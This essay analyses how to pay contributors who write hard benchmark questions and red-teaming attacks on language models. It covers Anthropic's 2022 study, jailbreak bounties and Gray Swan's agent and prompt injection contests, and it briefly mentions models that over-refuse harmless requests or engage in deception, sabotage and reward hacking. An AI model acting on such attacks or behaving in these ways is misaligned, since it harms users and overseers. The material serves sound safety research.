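If honest examples fool the model 30% of the time, validators must catch more than 70% of bad ones for honest work to earn more than cheating. That threshold rises to 90% when the success rate falls to 10%, and to 98% when it falls to 2%. Validation must therefore be stricter for stronger models, and it is hardest for very reliable targets, like the filter for violent text that Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, hired contractors to attack.

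The condition does not depend on the size of the bonus, $B$. Doubling $B$ doubles the average earnings from both kinds of example, so it can't make honesty the better choice. A larger bonus may even encourage cheating, because a contributor who would not cheat for 10 cents might do so for 10 dollars.

The rule that Nie and colleagues used gives an idea of how good validators have to be. Suppose each validator independently accepts a bad example with probability $a$. The example passes if the first two accept it, or if they split and the third accepts it, which together have probability

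$$a^2+2a^2(1-a)=3a^2-2a^3.$$

If each validator accepts one bad example in five, the group catches about 89.6% of them, which is slightly too few when honest examples succeed 10% of the time. If each validator accepts only one in ten, the group catches 97.2%, which is enough. But these figures assume that validators make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. A subtly misleading example is likely to mislead all three people for the same reason, and a contributor who is trying to cheat has a strong incentive to write one.

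Bad examples are also quicker to write. Suppose an honest attempt takes six minutes and a bad one takes two. In an hour, a contributor can make ten honest attempts, which earn one bonus on average if $q$ is 10%, or submit thirty bad examples, which earn more than one bonus unless validators catch at least 29 of them (96.7%). Checking only some of the submissions lowers the catch rate, because a developer that checks half of them cannot catch more than half of the bad ones.

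Penalties help much more than larger bonuses. Suppose a contributor who is caught loses future work worth twice the bonus. A bad example then earns $(1-v)B-2vB$ on average, and with $q$ at 10%, honesty pays better as long as validators catch more than 30% of bad examples. But honest contributors also make mistakes, and validators will judge some of their good examples to be wrong. A harsh penalty could drive away the people who attempt the hardest examples.

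Most contributors probably don't calculate like this, and many would not cheat even if it paid. But the condition also gives honest contributors a reason to submit examples they aren't sure are fair, and those are the ones that a strong model is likely to "get wrong".

### Two ways to buy a hard question

The same problem arises when developers buy difficult exam questions to test models. Writers for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in 2023, earned more when experts in the field agreed with their answer, and more when skilled people from outside the field failed to find it.

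Suppose a writer gets $E$ dollars when the experts agree and $N$ dollars when the non-experts fail. A hard question with a correct answer earns $E+N$. An easy question earns only $E$, and a question with a wrong answer usually earns only $N$, because the experts will not agree with it. The scheme is expensive because several people have to work through every question. It also doesn't target the weaknesses of any particular model, so a question that non-experts get wrong may be easy for a model.

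*Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 questions from many academic fields, used models to check that questions were hard enough. Several leading models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, and they could do no better than chance on a multiple-choice question. Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, offered a $500,000 prize pool that paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with a question in the final set could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed.

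*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors made over 70,000 attempts and about 13,000 questions passed the test against models. Experts then reviewed those questions, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a question that is supposed to be at the limit of human knowledge.

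A test of this kind collects wrong answers even if nobody cheats. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts contained an honest mistake in the answer, and no model gave the same wrong answer. All 3,500 attempts with mistaken answers would defeat the models, and they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers would have to find most of them to bring the error rate back to 5%. The 27% is only an illustration, because the real rate of mistakes is unknown and some attempts were probably revisions of the same question.

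Later audits found many problems. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the test and released a smaller set of questions it had checked.

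Phan and colleagues got lower figures in their own audits. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in one audit, and with about 18% in another that concentrated on biology, chemistry and health. The experts who disagreed may be wrong, but even 15.4% is large for a test that people use to compare models a few points apart. The makers offered rewards for error reports and cleaned up the questions in April 2025. They have also started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating.

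The most thorough revision was *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Outside experts checked each question and its answer, several models tried it eight times, and the company's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain.

The checks do not show that almost three-quarters of the answers were false, because some questions needed a missing condition or clearer notation, and some of the uncertain ones were in fields that the checkers did not know well enough. Still, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. Some of the apparent failures that had qualified questions for the exam were therefore not failures. Alibaba's checkers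 used models' answers as evidence, which may have biased some revised answers towards what models tend to say, so the true gain could be smaller.

These results also matter for schemes that pay more when the model is confidently wrong, as Attenberg and colleagues did. Their software was crude by current standards, and ordinary people could easily tell when it was wrong. When a contributor disagrees with a strong model that is very confident, the contributor may well be wrong. A bonus that rises with the model's confidence would then pay most for some of the worst examples, unless validators are good enough to catch them.

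GPQA's approach seems safer for questions with definite answers, because it rewards correctness directly. The two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so their error rates can't show which way of paying writers is safer. A developer that needs questions its model gets wrong could combine the two approaches by testing each question on the model first, then paying the writer only if independent experts reach the same answer.

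### Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study

Red-teaming for harmful behaviour has no answer key, so it is harder to tell when a contributor has earned a bonus. In one of the largest published exercises, Anthropic paid people for completing conversations, whether or not the attacks worked. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 workers in the United States. Of these workers, 307 were recruited through MTurk and received $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, which put their pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15. The other 17 were freelancers hired through Upwork at $20 an hour.

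Before each conversation, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. The instructions gave workers some suggested topics, but asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one subject. At every turn the model produced two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch bad behaviour, and gave Anthropic a pair of replies for training a preference model for harmlessness. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

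The workers did not know which of twelve models they were attacking. Anthropic used four types of model, each in three sizes. The first type had almost no protection, and the second had only example conversations showing good behaviour. The third wrote sixteen replies each time and offered the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF. The models that wrote sixteen replies were the hardest to attack, though often because they were evasive. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no clear change with size.

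About 50 people made about 80% of the attacks, which works out to more than 600 each on average. Some workers were also much better at attacking the models than others. Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for differences between workers and found that their main comparisons between models still held. But the adjustment cannot add the kinds of attack that a more varied group might have tried. When Anthropic's own staff attacked the models informally, they found a type of role-playing attack that was missing from the dataset. The dataset also contained no attacks involving computer code, even though the models had been trained partly on code.

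Some workers produced poor data by using a fill-in-the-blank attack, repeatedly asking for an insult while changing only the group it was aimed at and the letter it began with. They could write many attacks this way without thinking about whether any of them was useful. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to MTurk paying per task, which rewards people for finishing as many tasks as possible in the time they have.

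A fooling bonus might not have fixed this, because each variation on a template that worked would have earned another bonus. Anthropic would also have needed people to agree on which attacks had succeeded. Workers reported success about 35% of the time. Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations, and their agreement with each other and the original worker was only 0.32 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the five-point scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the original worker raised it to 0.55 at best. If honest attacks succeed 35% of the time, validators must reject more than 65% of false claims for honest work to earn more than lying. That is a modest requirement for questions with clear answers, but people who disagree this much about success might not meet it.

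Some disagreements came from a lack of expertise. A worker might persuade a model to give instructions for making a weapon or a drug, but neither the worker nor an ordinary reviewer could tell whether the instructions would work. Ganguli and colleagues suggest bringing in specialist organisations for such subjects, which would cost far more than their crowdworkers did. They estimate that they paid the workers at least $60,000, or roughly $1.50 per attack, although engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold.

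### The wellbeing of hired red-teamers

Red-teamers spend their working hours trying to produce hateful, violent or sexual material, and reviewers have to read the results. Before starting, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on the safety of staff exposed to harmful content at large technology companies. They then warned workers clearly about what they might see and told them to attempt only what they felt comfortable with. Nobody had to attack a particular topic. The researchers also encouraged workers to take breaks, go for a walk, talk to a friend, limit their hours and switch to less unpleasant tasks.

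The researchers took more precautions with reviewers, who read harmful conversations they had not chosen to start. They gave this work only to Upwork freelancers, with whom they had a closer relationship. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. They could also ask questions, report problems or talk about other things in a chat channel with each other and the research staff.

The interviewees advised paying for time, because strict quotas add to the stress of disturbing work. Anthropic did this for reviewers, paying them at least $20 an hour, but it paid the MTurk workers who wrote most of the attacks by the set. Paying by the set also encouraged fill-in-the-blank attacks, so an hourly rate might have reduced both those attacks and the workers' stress.

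Reviewers reported little distress. In a survey, they rated how strongly the work had made them feel various emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The averages were 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed, 0.24 for afraid and 1.73 for attentive. Several said the work was fun, and the researchers heard similar comments from the attack writers.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The ratings came from 49 optional survey responses by 15 people. Anyone who found the work upsetting could have stopped before filling in many surveys, and freelancers who hope for more work may hesitate to complain to the people who hire them. The survey also covered reviewing rather than attacking, and could not measure the effects of doing either job full-time for a year.

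Paying a bonus for each successful attack could weaken these protections. In Anthropic's study, requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. With such a bonus, writers who used their freedom to avoid violent topics would probably have earned less. Developers can reduce that pressure by paying a good hourly rate for attacks on the most disturbing subjects and by letting people switch to other work at the same rate.

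## Bounties and prize contests for red-teamers

In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers earned the same for a set of conversations whether or not any of their attacks worked. A bounty instead pays a fixed price for a valid finding, so people who find nothing aren't paid. In a contest, pay also depends on how well other people do. Many schemes mix the two, for example by paying a bounty only to the first person who reports a flaw.

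### A fixed price for a finding

A developer that offers a bounty doesn't need to know in advance who is good at the work, and it pays nothing for failed attempts, so the red-teamers bear the financial risk. Suppose a developer offers $25,000 to the first team that finds a certain kind of flaw. Fifty equally able teams take part, with a 20% chance that at least one succeeds. Each team can then expect to earn $100, which is very little for a few weeks' work. Such an offer will mostly attract people who overrate their chances, enjoy the puzzle or want the recognition.

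Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered bounties for a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. A bounty for one forbidden answer would mostly reward lucky phrasings, because a red-teamer can keep rewording a question until the model answers. A method that works on ten questions is more likely to reveal a real weakness.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a version of Claude with filters on its input and output. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that covered ten questions. Nobody found one, but this early version also refused many harmless requests, which makes the result less impressive. In February 2025, Anthropic put an improved version online for a week. It reported that 339 people spent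 about 3,700 hours on the challenge and that four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000. That is about $15 per hour of effort, close to the minimum Anthropic's crowdworkers earned in 2022, but nearly all participants earned nothing. The two tests had different targets and different participants, so they can't show whether opening the bounty to the public explains the different results. In May 2025, Anthropic raised its top award to $25,000.

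OpenAI's 2025 bounties for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 had similar terms. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten questions about biological and chemical dangers with one jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several. In effect, it was offering an extra $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on every question.

OpenAI's latest terms concern security holes in its products, which differ from a model giving forbidden answers. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the increase in November 2026. *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical hole in a core product such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for an exceptional finding. Bonuses for good reports, loyalty and temporary campaigns can add as much as $72,000.

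Some of these terms would suit red-teaming too. The campaigns pay more for flaws in new features, so OpenAI can direct people to where it most wants them to search. Anyone who reported a flaw in the 30 days before the increase also gets the difference between the old and new rates. Without that promise, people who expected an increase would have a reason to delay their reports.

### Paying for a documented flaw

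A single bad reply from a model shows that it can fail, which its developer already knew. In August 2024, the organisers of a red-teaming challenge at DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas, asked for stronger evidence. They provided an open model called OLMo, a filter to protect it, and a model card, which describes what a model can do and how often it fails. Participants earned bounties by showing that the card was wrong or incomplete.

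One kind of statement on the card was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. If the true figure is 90%, a red-teamer who tries 20 questions will get about two toxic answers, but a model that refuses exactly 95% would also give at least two about 26% of the time. Ten toxic answers to 100 questions would be much better evidence, because the 95% model would give at least that many only about 3% of the time. Collecting so many samples is duller than looking for a jailbreak, and paying per break gives red-teamers no reason to do it.

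The winner of the prize for best single submission wrote about the experience for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The winner's first submission, an ordinary jailbreak, earned a bounty after the winner got advice from the adjudicators and added some statistics. On the second day, the organisers introduced a harder tier for substantial flaws, which required hundreds of samples. They also stopped accepting submissions in languages other than English, because the adjudicators had struggled to grade replies in Japanese and Korean.

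The winner then found that the model would give legal advice and describe laws that did not exist. The model was slow to reply, so the winner stopped after eight prompts and sent in a report. The adjudicators said the report was close to earning a high-tier bounty but needed 20 prompts, so the winner wrote 12 more. OLMo's model card later gained a warning that the model might give professional advice by accident.

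In this case, the bounty clearly paid for evidence that the red-teamer would not otherwise have collected. But this account comes from someone who did well, and others may have found the new rules confusing, as the winner did at first. The method also takes a lot of the adjudicators' time. *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) reports 495 participants, and human adjudicators had to read each report and decide whether it justified a change to the card.

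In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding flaws in gpt-oss-20b, an open model it had just released. Entrants could submit up to five flaws that nobody had reported before, with evidence that others could reproduce. OpenAI was interested in behaviour such as deception, sabotage and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Expert judges considered how severe, widespread and new each flaw was.

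The limit of five submissions gave entrants a reason to choose their best work rather than send in dozens of variants. Judges can recognise a new flaw only if they know the old ones well, and entrants can't be sure what the judges will count as new. Paying for novelty therefore makes income less predictable for the people a developer wants to attract.

### How prizes affect effort

The organiser of a contest doesn't have to put a value on each finding. It only has to decide who did better. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out how hard people try under such a scheme. Suppose two equally able contestants compete for a first prize $W_1$ and a second prize $W_2$, and the result depends partly on luck. One more attempt raises a contestant's chance of winning by $g$, so it is worth $g(W_1-W_2)$. If the total cost of $e$ attempts is $ce^2/2$,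 as in the simple effort model, each contestant makes

$$e=\frac{g(W_1-W_2)}{c}$$

attempts. With a gap of $200 between the prizes, $c=2$, and a gain of five percentage points from each attempt, that is five attempts. Prizes of $300 and $100 lead to the same effort as prizes of $200 and nothing, because both contestants are sure of the first $100. The sure money can still be useful, since it may persuade people to enter.

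If luck matters more, so that an extra attempt adds only 2.5 percentage points, the contestants make half as many attempts, and the organiser would have to double the gap to restore their effort. Large differences in ability also reduce effort. When one person is almost certain to win, another attempt hardly changes anyone's chances, so everyone, including the favourite, has reason to ease off. These contests are prone to this because a few people are much better at red-teaming than everyone else.

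Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, asked how to divide a fixed sum to get the most total effort when contestants know their own ability but not their rivals'. If each extra hour of work is no harder than the one before, it is best to give all the money to the winner. A second prize encourages middling contestants, but total effort falls because the strongest have less to gain from coming first. If each hour is harder than the last, several prizes can be better, because it takes much less money to get a first hour from another contestant than a thirteenth from the favourite.

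One argument for offering several prizes is that red-teaming is tiring. Another is that a developer wants people to find different weaknesses as well as work hard, whereas the organiser in Moldovanu and Sela's model cares only about total effort. Ten people who work for ten hours each will probably try more kinds of attack than one person who works for a hundred. A single large prize makes more sense when the developer wants one exceptional finding, such as a universal jailbreak, and has little use for the runners-up's findings.

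### What a shared pool buys

An organiser can also divide a pool of money equally among all the breaks. Each break then has a price, but nobody knows it until the contest ends. Let the pool be $V$ dollars and let each break cost a contestant $c$ dollars in time and effort. A contestant who makes $x$ of the $X$ breaks in the contest gains

$$V\frac{x}{X}-cx.$$

Another break gives this contestant a larger share of the pool, but it also slightly reduces the value of the breaks they already have. They stop when one more break would bring in exactly what it costs:

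$$V\frac{X-x}{X^2}=c.$$

If there are $n$ equally able contestants, each makes $x=X/n$ breaks. Putting this into the equation gives the value of a break:

$$\frac{V}{X}=\frac{cn}{n-1}.$$

If 100 contestants compete for a $15,000 pool and each break costs $2 to make, each contestant makes about 74 breaks worth $2.02 apiece. Each contestant earns $150 for effort that costs $148.50.

If a new kind of attack takes $10 worth of effort to find, nobody will look for it for the money, because it counts as one break and earns $2.02. Contestants will submit the cheapest breaks that count instead. Doubling the prize pool to $30,000 doesn't help, because contestants make twice as many breaks that take $2 of effort, and each still earns $2.02.

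A larger prize pool buys more of the same breaks unless the contest limits repeats, in which case it can buy harder ones. Suppose each of 100 contestants can claim only 40 breaks that cost $2 to make, and any others cost $5. With a $15,000 pool, everyone makes only the 40 cheap breaks, because each break pays $3.75, which is too little to justify a $5 one. With $30,000, everyone also makes about 19 of the harder breaks, and each break pays $5.05.

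### The 2025 agent contest and its prize table

Gray Swan ran a contest in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Contestants attacked 22 anonymised models in 44 scenarios. In each scenario, the model acted as an agent with simulated tools, and contestants tried to make it do something prohibited, such as reveal private data. The organisers released new target behaviours in four waves. AI judges ruled immediately on each claimed success, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

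Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists five kinds of cash prize, worth $171,800 altogether.

| Prize | Total | Who gets it | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank prizes | $86,000 | The people with the most breaks: the top 40 in each of the first two waves, the top 60 in the third and the top 100 overall | Breaking many combinations of model and behaviour, quickly |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Everyone with breaks, in proportion to their number, from three pools of $15,000 | Making easy breaks, even with no hope of a high rank |
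| First-break bounties | $25,800 | The first person to break all of a wave's behaviours on a given model, who gets $300 | Speed, and persistence with the hardest behaviours |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | The 20 people who find the most harmless requests that models refuse, who get $500 each | Looking for models that are too cautious |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | The first 50 new users to make a break, who get $100 each | Joining, and trying until something works |

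Gray Swan counted only one break per person for each combination of model and behaviour, so someone who found an easy attack on a weak model could collect for it once and then had to try another behaviour or model. The limit appears to have worked. Gray Swan (2025) lists 118,905 conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than with any other model, although only one model was harder to break. It lists 76,228 with Llama 3.3 70B, the easiest to break. Without the limit, a contestant who wanted money from the shared pool would have had a strong incentive to keep attacking Llama.

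The rule worked less well for the top contestants. The leading five all finished with exactly 924 breaks, which is 44 behaviours times 21 models, so they had probably run out of breaks that counted. Gray Swan ranked them by speed, so whoever finished soonest won the first prize of $2,000 and the slowest of the five won $1,000. A developer would presumably have preferred them to spend the remaining time on new kinds of attack.

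First-break bounties were a partial remedy. Each of the 86 bounties could be won only once, so after contestants claimed those for the weak models, the remaining money was all on the strong ones. A contestant who had broken eight of nine behaviours also had a good reason to keep working on the ninth, which was likely to be the hardest. But a runner-up earned nothing from the bounty, so people who doubted they could finish first had little reason to start.

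The shared pools were for people further down the rankings, but their terms were not very generous. Gray Swan counted only the first 15,000 breaks. If that limit applied to each pool separately, the contest's 62,000 breaks still exceeded the three pools' combined limit. In at least one pool, each break was worth only $1, and latecomers got nothing. Gray Swan also paid only people who had won at least $100 in total, and carried smaller sums over to later contests. Someone with 30 easy breaks would have received no cash at the time. The newcomers' prize was $100, enough to qualify for payment by itself.

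A model trained only on successful attacks may learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious, and adding more attacks would make this worse. The prize for over-refusals addresses this problem. Gray Swan required each person's examples to differ meaningfully from one another, even across models, which made it harder to win by changing a few words.

Several other rules affected the attacks the organisers received. Contestants had to write their attacks by hand, since a program could have filled the pools with variants. Most of the harmful content had to come from the model, so contestants could not write it themselves and have the model repeat it. They also had to keep their attacks secret until 30 days after the contest. Secrecy preserves each contestant's advantage and makes people more likely to try different things, but it also leads many of them to spend time rediscovering the same attack.

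### What the agent contest cost

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 were breaks. The prize money comes to $2.77 per break, or about 10 cents per attempt. In 2022, Anthropic had paid its crowdworkers roughly $1.50 per attack, including failed ones. Contest attempts may have been shorter than Anthropic's conversations, but they cost less mainly because only 161 people, fewer than 10% of the contestants, won any cash. The contest figures exclude what the sponsors paid for judges, staff and the use of the models.

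The top ten contestants made 14% of the breaks and won 31% of the money, between $2,555 and $9,262 each. They earned about $6.00 per break, compared with $2.22 for everyone else. The highest earner came fourth in the overall ranking. Only $10,000 of the top ten's $53,712 came from that ranking, and the rest came from other prizes. Gray Swan also offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews, which may have been worth more than the cash to some.

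The prizes for the overall ranking were fairly flat. The 90 people ranked 11th to 100th shared $35,000, or about $389 each. This is close to the design Moldovanu and Sela's argument supports when extra hours are tiring, because spreading prizes gives many people something to aim for. Gray Swan did not run the same contest with one large prize, so the result does not prove that the design was right.

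*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers made a benchmark from the breaks. They used a stricter AI judge to remove doubtful ones, then chose up to five for each combination of model and behaviour. This left 4,700 attacks, at a prize cost of about $37 each. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, the maximum was 4,840, so the contest produced about 13 times as many breaks as the benchmark had room for. The surplus had other uses, because the sponsoring labs received the full set of attacks. But an organiser that mainly wanted a benchmark could have moved money from the shared pools to the combinations that few people had broken.

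Direct and indirect attacks also counted equally toward the rankings and the pools, despite a large difference in difficulty. Zou and colleagues found that indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in material an agent reads, succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, while direct attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7%. A session can include several attempts, so both figures are higher than the 3.5% of attempts that succeeded overall.

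Gray Swan's next contest, *Dangerous Reasoning*, in May 2025, was about deceptive reasoning and had $20,800 in prizes. Its page lists $15,000 for the people with the most breaks in each wave, so rank determined a larger share of the money than before. The first week was an unpaid warm-up for people to learn the interface and for the organisers to find faults in it.

### A smaller contest with harder breaks

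In late 2025, Gray Swan held a three-week contest limited to indirect prompt injections, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026, gives the results for 13 models. An attack usually counted as a break only if it made the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its reply to the user. A program checked the agent's actions in most scenarios, and an AI judge scored the reply.

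| | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Prompt injection contest, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Breaks | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Breaks per 100 attempts | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Prize money per attempt | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Prize money per break | $2.77 | $4.63 |
| Prize money per benchmark attack | $37 | $15 |

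The smaller contest paid more for each break but less for each attack that went into its benchmark. Its organisers could take up to nine attacks per combination of model and scenario, and they used 2,679 of the 8,648 breaks, a much larger share than in the spring contest. This supports the view that the spring contest bought more easy breaks than it needed, though the two benchmarks also used different selection rules.

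Contestants could see the agent's reply to an attack before deciding whether to submit it. They submitted about one attempt in four, and the judges accepted 13% of the submissions. There was apparently no penalty for submitting a doubtful case, so contestants had little reason to be selective. If the judges had been human experts instead of programs, an organiser might have wanted to limit submissions or deduct points for rejected ones.

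The top 50 users accounted for about 88% of both attempts and breaks. The 50 most successful people averaged about 150 breaks each, and the others averaged between two and three. The organisers didn't know in advance who those 50 would be, so they couldn't have hired them instead of running a public contest. The similar shares of attempts and breaks suggest that the leaders got more breaks mainly because they tried more often, rather than because they had a higher success rate, though the busiest 50 and the most successful 50 may not have been the same people.

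For each model, breaks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest. Another $40,000 might therefore have bought another 8,600 breaks, but not necessarily new kinds of break. The researchers found one group of 63 very similar attacks, all from one person, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The template behind these attacks was a single important discovery. Three other groups of similar attacks also came from one person each. The organisers removed exact duplicates from the data, but a contestant could still get another break by changing a few words to suit the next scenario.

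### Should every break earn the same?

Contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5%. If every break had earned the average of $4.63, an attempt would have been worth about 39 cents against Gemini and 2 cents against Claude. The organisers anonymised the models and listed them in a different order for each contestant, so contestants could not pick out a weak model beforehand, but they could find one by trying.

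Attacks that broke the strongest model were also more informative. The researchers took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44% to 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded in 25% to 64% of tries against other weak models, but in only 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none against Opus. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in the spring contest, and suggest measuring an attack's strength by the number of models it works on.

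Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, which were perhaps the easiest ones for any model. Some of the attacks' success on other models may therefore have come from the scenario rather than the attack. The researchers could have separated these effects by comparing attacks on strong and weak models within the same scenario. Contestants also reused ideas from one model on another, and an attack did not always work when the researchers repeated it on the same model. Even so, the gap between 0% and at least 44% is wide enough that some of it is probably real.

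This is a strong argument against paying the same for a break on every model, at least for a developer that wants to find general weaknesses. The developer could instead set the price of a break in inverse proportion to the rate at which attacks on that model succeed. With the same $40,000 and the same attempts, a break would have earned about $29 against Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.73 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt on any model would have been worth about 15 cents on average, so contestants would have had no financial reason to prefer weak targets.

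The price should not depend directly on the share of attempts that fail, because contestants could raise it by failing on purpose. Basing it on the number of people who succeed is safer. Microsoft did something like this in a contest for attacks on an AI email assistant, held from December 2024 to January 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) lists prizes of $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the top four teams. Each level combined a scenario, a model and a defence. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) explains that teams earned extra points for levels that few others solved and for being among the first to solve a level.

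This rule rewards secrecy as well as difficulty, because a team that shares its solution lowers its own score. The prizes were also much more concentrated than Gray Swan's. The contest had 621 registrations, but only four places won money, so a team in tenth place halfway through had little financial reason to continue.

Higher prices for strong models can also distort comparisons between models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the prompt injection contest, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents model comparison as one benefit of such contests. A fair comparison requires similar effort against each model. In this contest, between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and models with more attackers were not noticeably easier to break. If a break of Claude had paid 17 times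 as much as a break of Gemini, the best contestants would probably have concentrated on Claude and made it look weaker than it was. An organiser could avoid this by paying equally in the first week to compare the models, then raising the prices for the strongest ones.

The maker of a weak model may also prefer equal pay, because it needs to know how its own model fails even if the same attacks would never work on a competitor's. A contest with several sponsors has to satisfy all of them.

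### A scoring formula that rewarded short prompts

HackAPrompt, a contest held in 2023, gave more points for difficult levels and for short attacks. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*. There were ten levels, each with a stricter defence against attempts to make a model say a particular phrase. The score for a level was

$$\text{level}\times(10{,}000-\text{tokens}),$$

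where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Contestants got double points for attacks on ChatGPT, which the organisers considered harder to break than the other two models.

A 20-token prompt that solved level 9 would have scored 89,820 points before any doubling. A 30-token prompt would have scored only 90 points less, so length hardly mattered compared with solving another level or switching to ChatGPT. But nobody solved level 10, so once the leading contestants had solved the other nine, they could overtake each other only by shortening their prompts.

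More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts for the contest, and Schulhoff and colleagues found that contestants worked hard to shorten their entries as the deadline approached. Length was a small part of the scoring formula, but the best contestants spent much of their final effort on it. Short attacks are convenient for researchers because they contain less text that is irrelevant to why the attack works. But a shorter version of a known attack is of little use to a developer, since real attackers can write as much as they like.

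The five-way tie in Gray Swan's 2025 contest had a similar effect, except that speed decided the order. Once the strongest contestants have done everything else, the tie-breaker will become their main goal. Transfer to new models would be a more useful tie-breaker than length or speed. The organiser could keep a few models hidden, run the tied contestants' attacks on them after the deadline, and rank the contestants by how many attacks worked.

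### Larger prizes in 2026

Gray Swan's prompt injection contest became a regular event. Reflection lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The largest round began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, seven and a half times as much as a year earlier. Kahn reported that new scenarios came out each week until early November. Reflection describes the October round as a bug bounty and says the targets were agents in the software that customers use.

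At the 2025 price of $4.63 per break, $300,000 would buy about 65,000 breaks. Models have become harder to attack since then, so the real number is likely to be much lower. The contest could still be good value, because a few hundred attacks that work on current products could be worth more to a developer than thousands that no longer work.

Gray Swan also has to keep people interested between contests. Its online community grew to about 15,000 people, and its chief executive told Kahn that the number would be falling if the company had not worked hard to keep them. It now offers year-round beginners' challenges, training certificates, and invitations for the best performers to join paid testing work. These benefits don't depend on winning a particular contest, which matters when nine out of ten entrants may win no money.

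The models in Gray Swan's public contests have their safeguards switched on. When a lab wants people to attack a model without safeguards, Gray Swan uses private contests with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements. This gives up the chance to discover talented outsiders, but few developers would want to offer strangers a prize for getting dangerous information out of an unprotected model.

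An attack that works on many models is useful to all their developers, so each has a reason to wait for a competitor to pay for it. Joint sponsorship also helps with this problem, because labs that stay out can be denied the data. Most of the data from the late-2025 contest went only to the participating labs and to the British and American government institutes.

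## Scoring human debaters and their judges

A program can often confirm that a red-teamer has succeeded in making a model misbehave, but a debater succeeds by changing what a judge believes. A debate project therefore needs incentives for debaters to argue as well as they can and for judges to think carefully and report honestly how sure they are.

In the New York University debates about science-fiction stories, 19 people took turns debating and judging. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour, regardless of their scores. The scores counted only towards separate leaderboards for judges, debaters defending right answers and debaters defending wrong answers. Debaters therefore didn't lose standing when they were assigned a wrong answer, which was harder to defend. Six of the 19 belonged to the research team, so they had their own reasons to take the scores seriously.

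### Rewarding judges for honest probabilities

At the end of a debate, the judge divides 100% between the two answers. Michael and colleagues gave the judge a score of

$$\log_2 p-0.05t,$$

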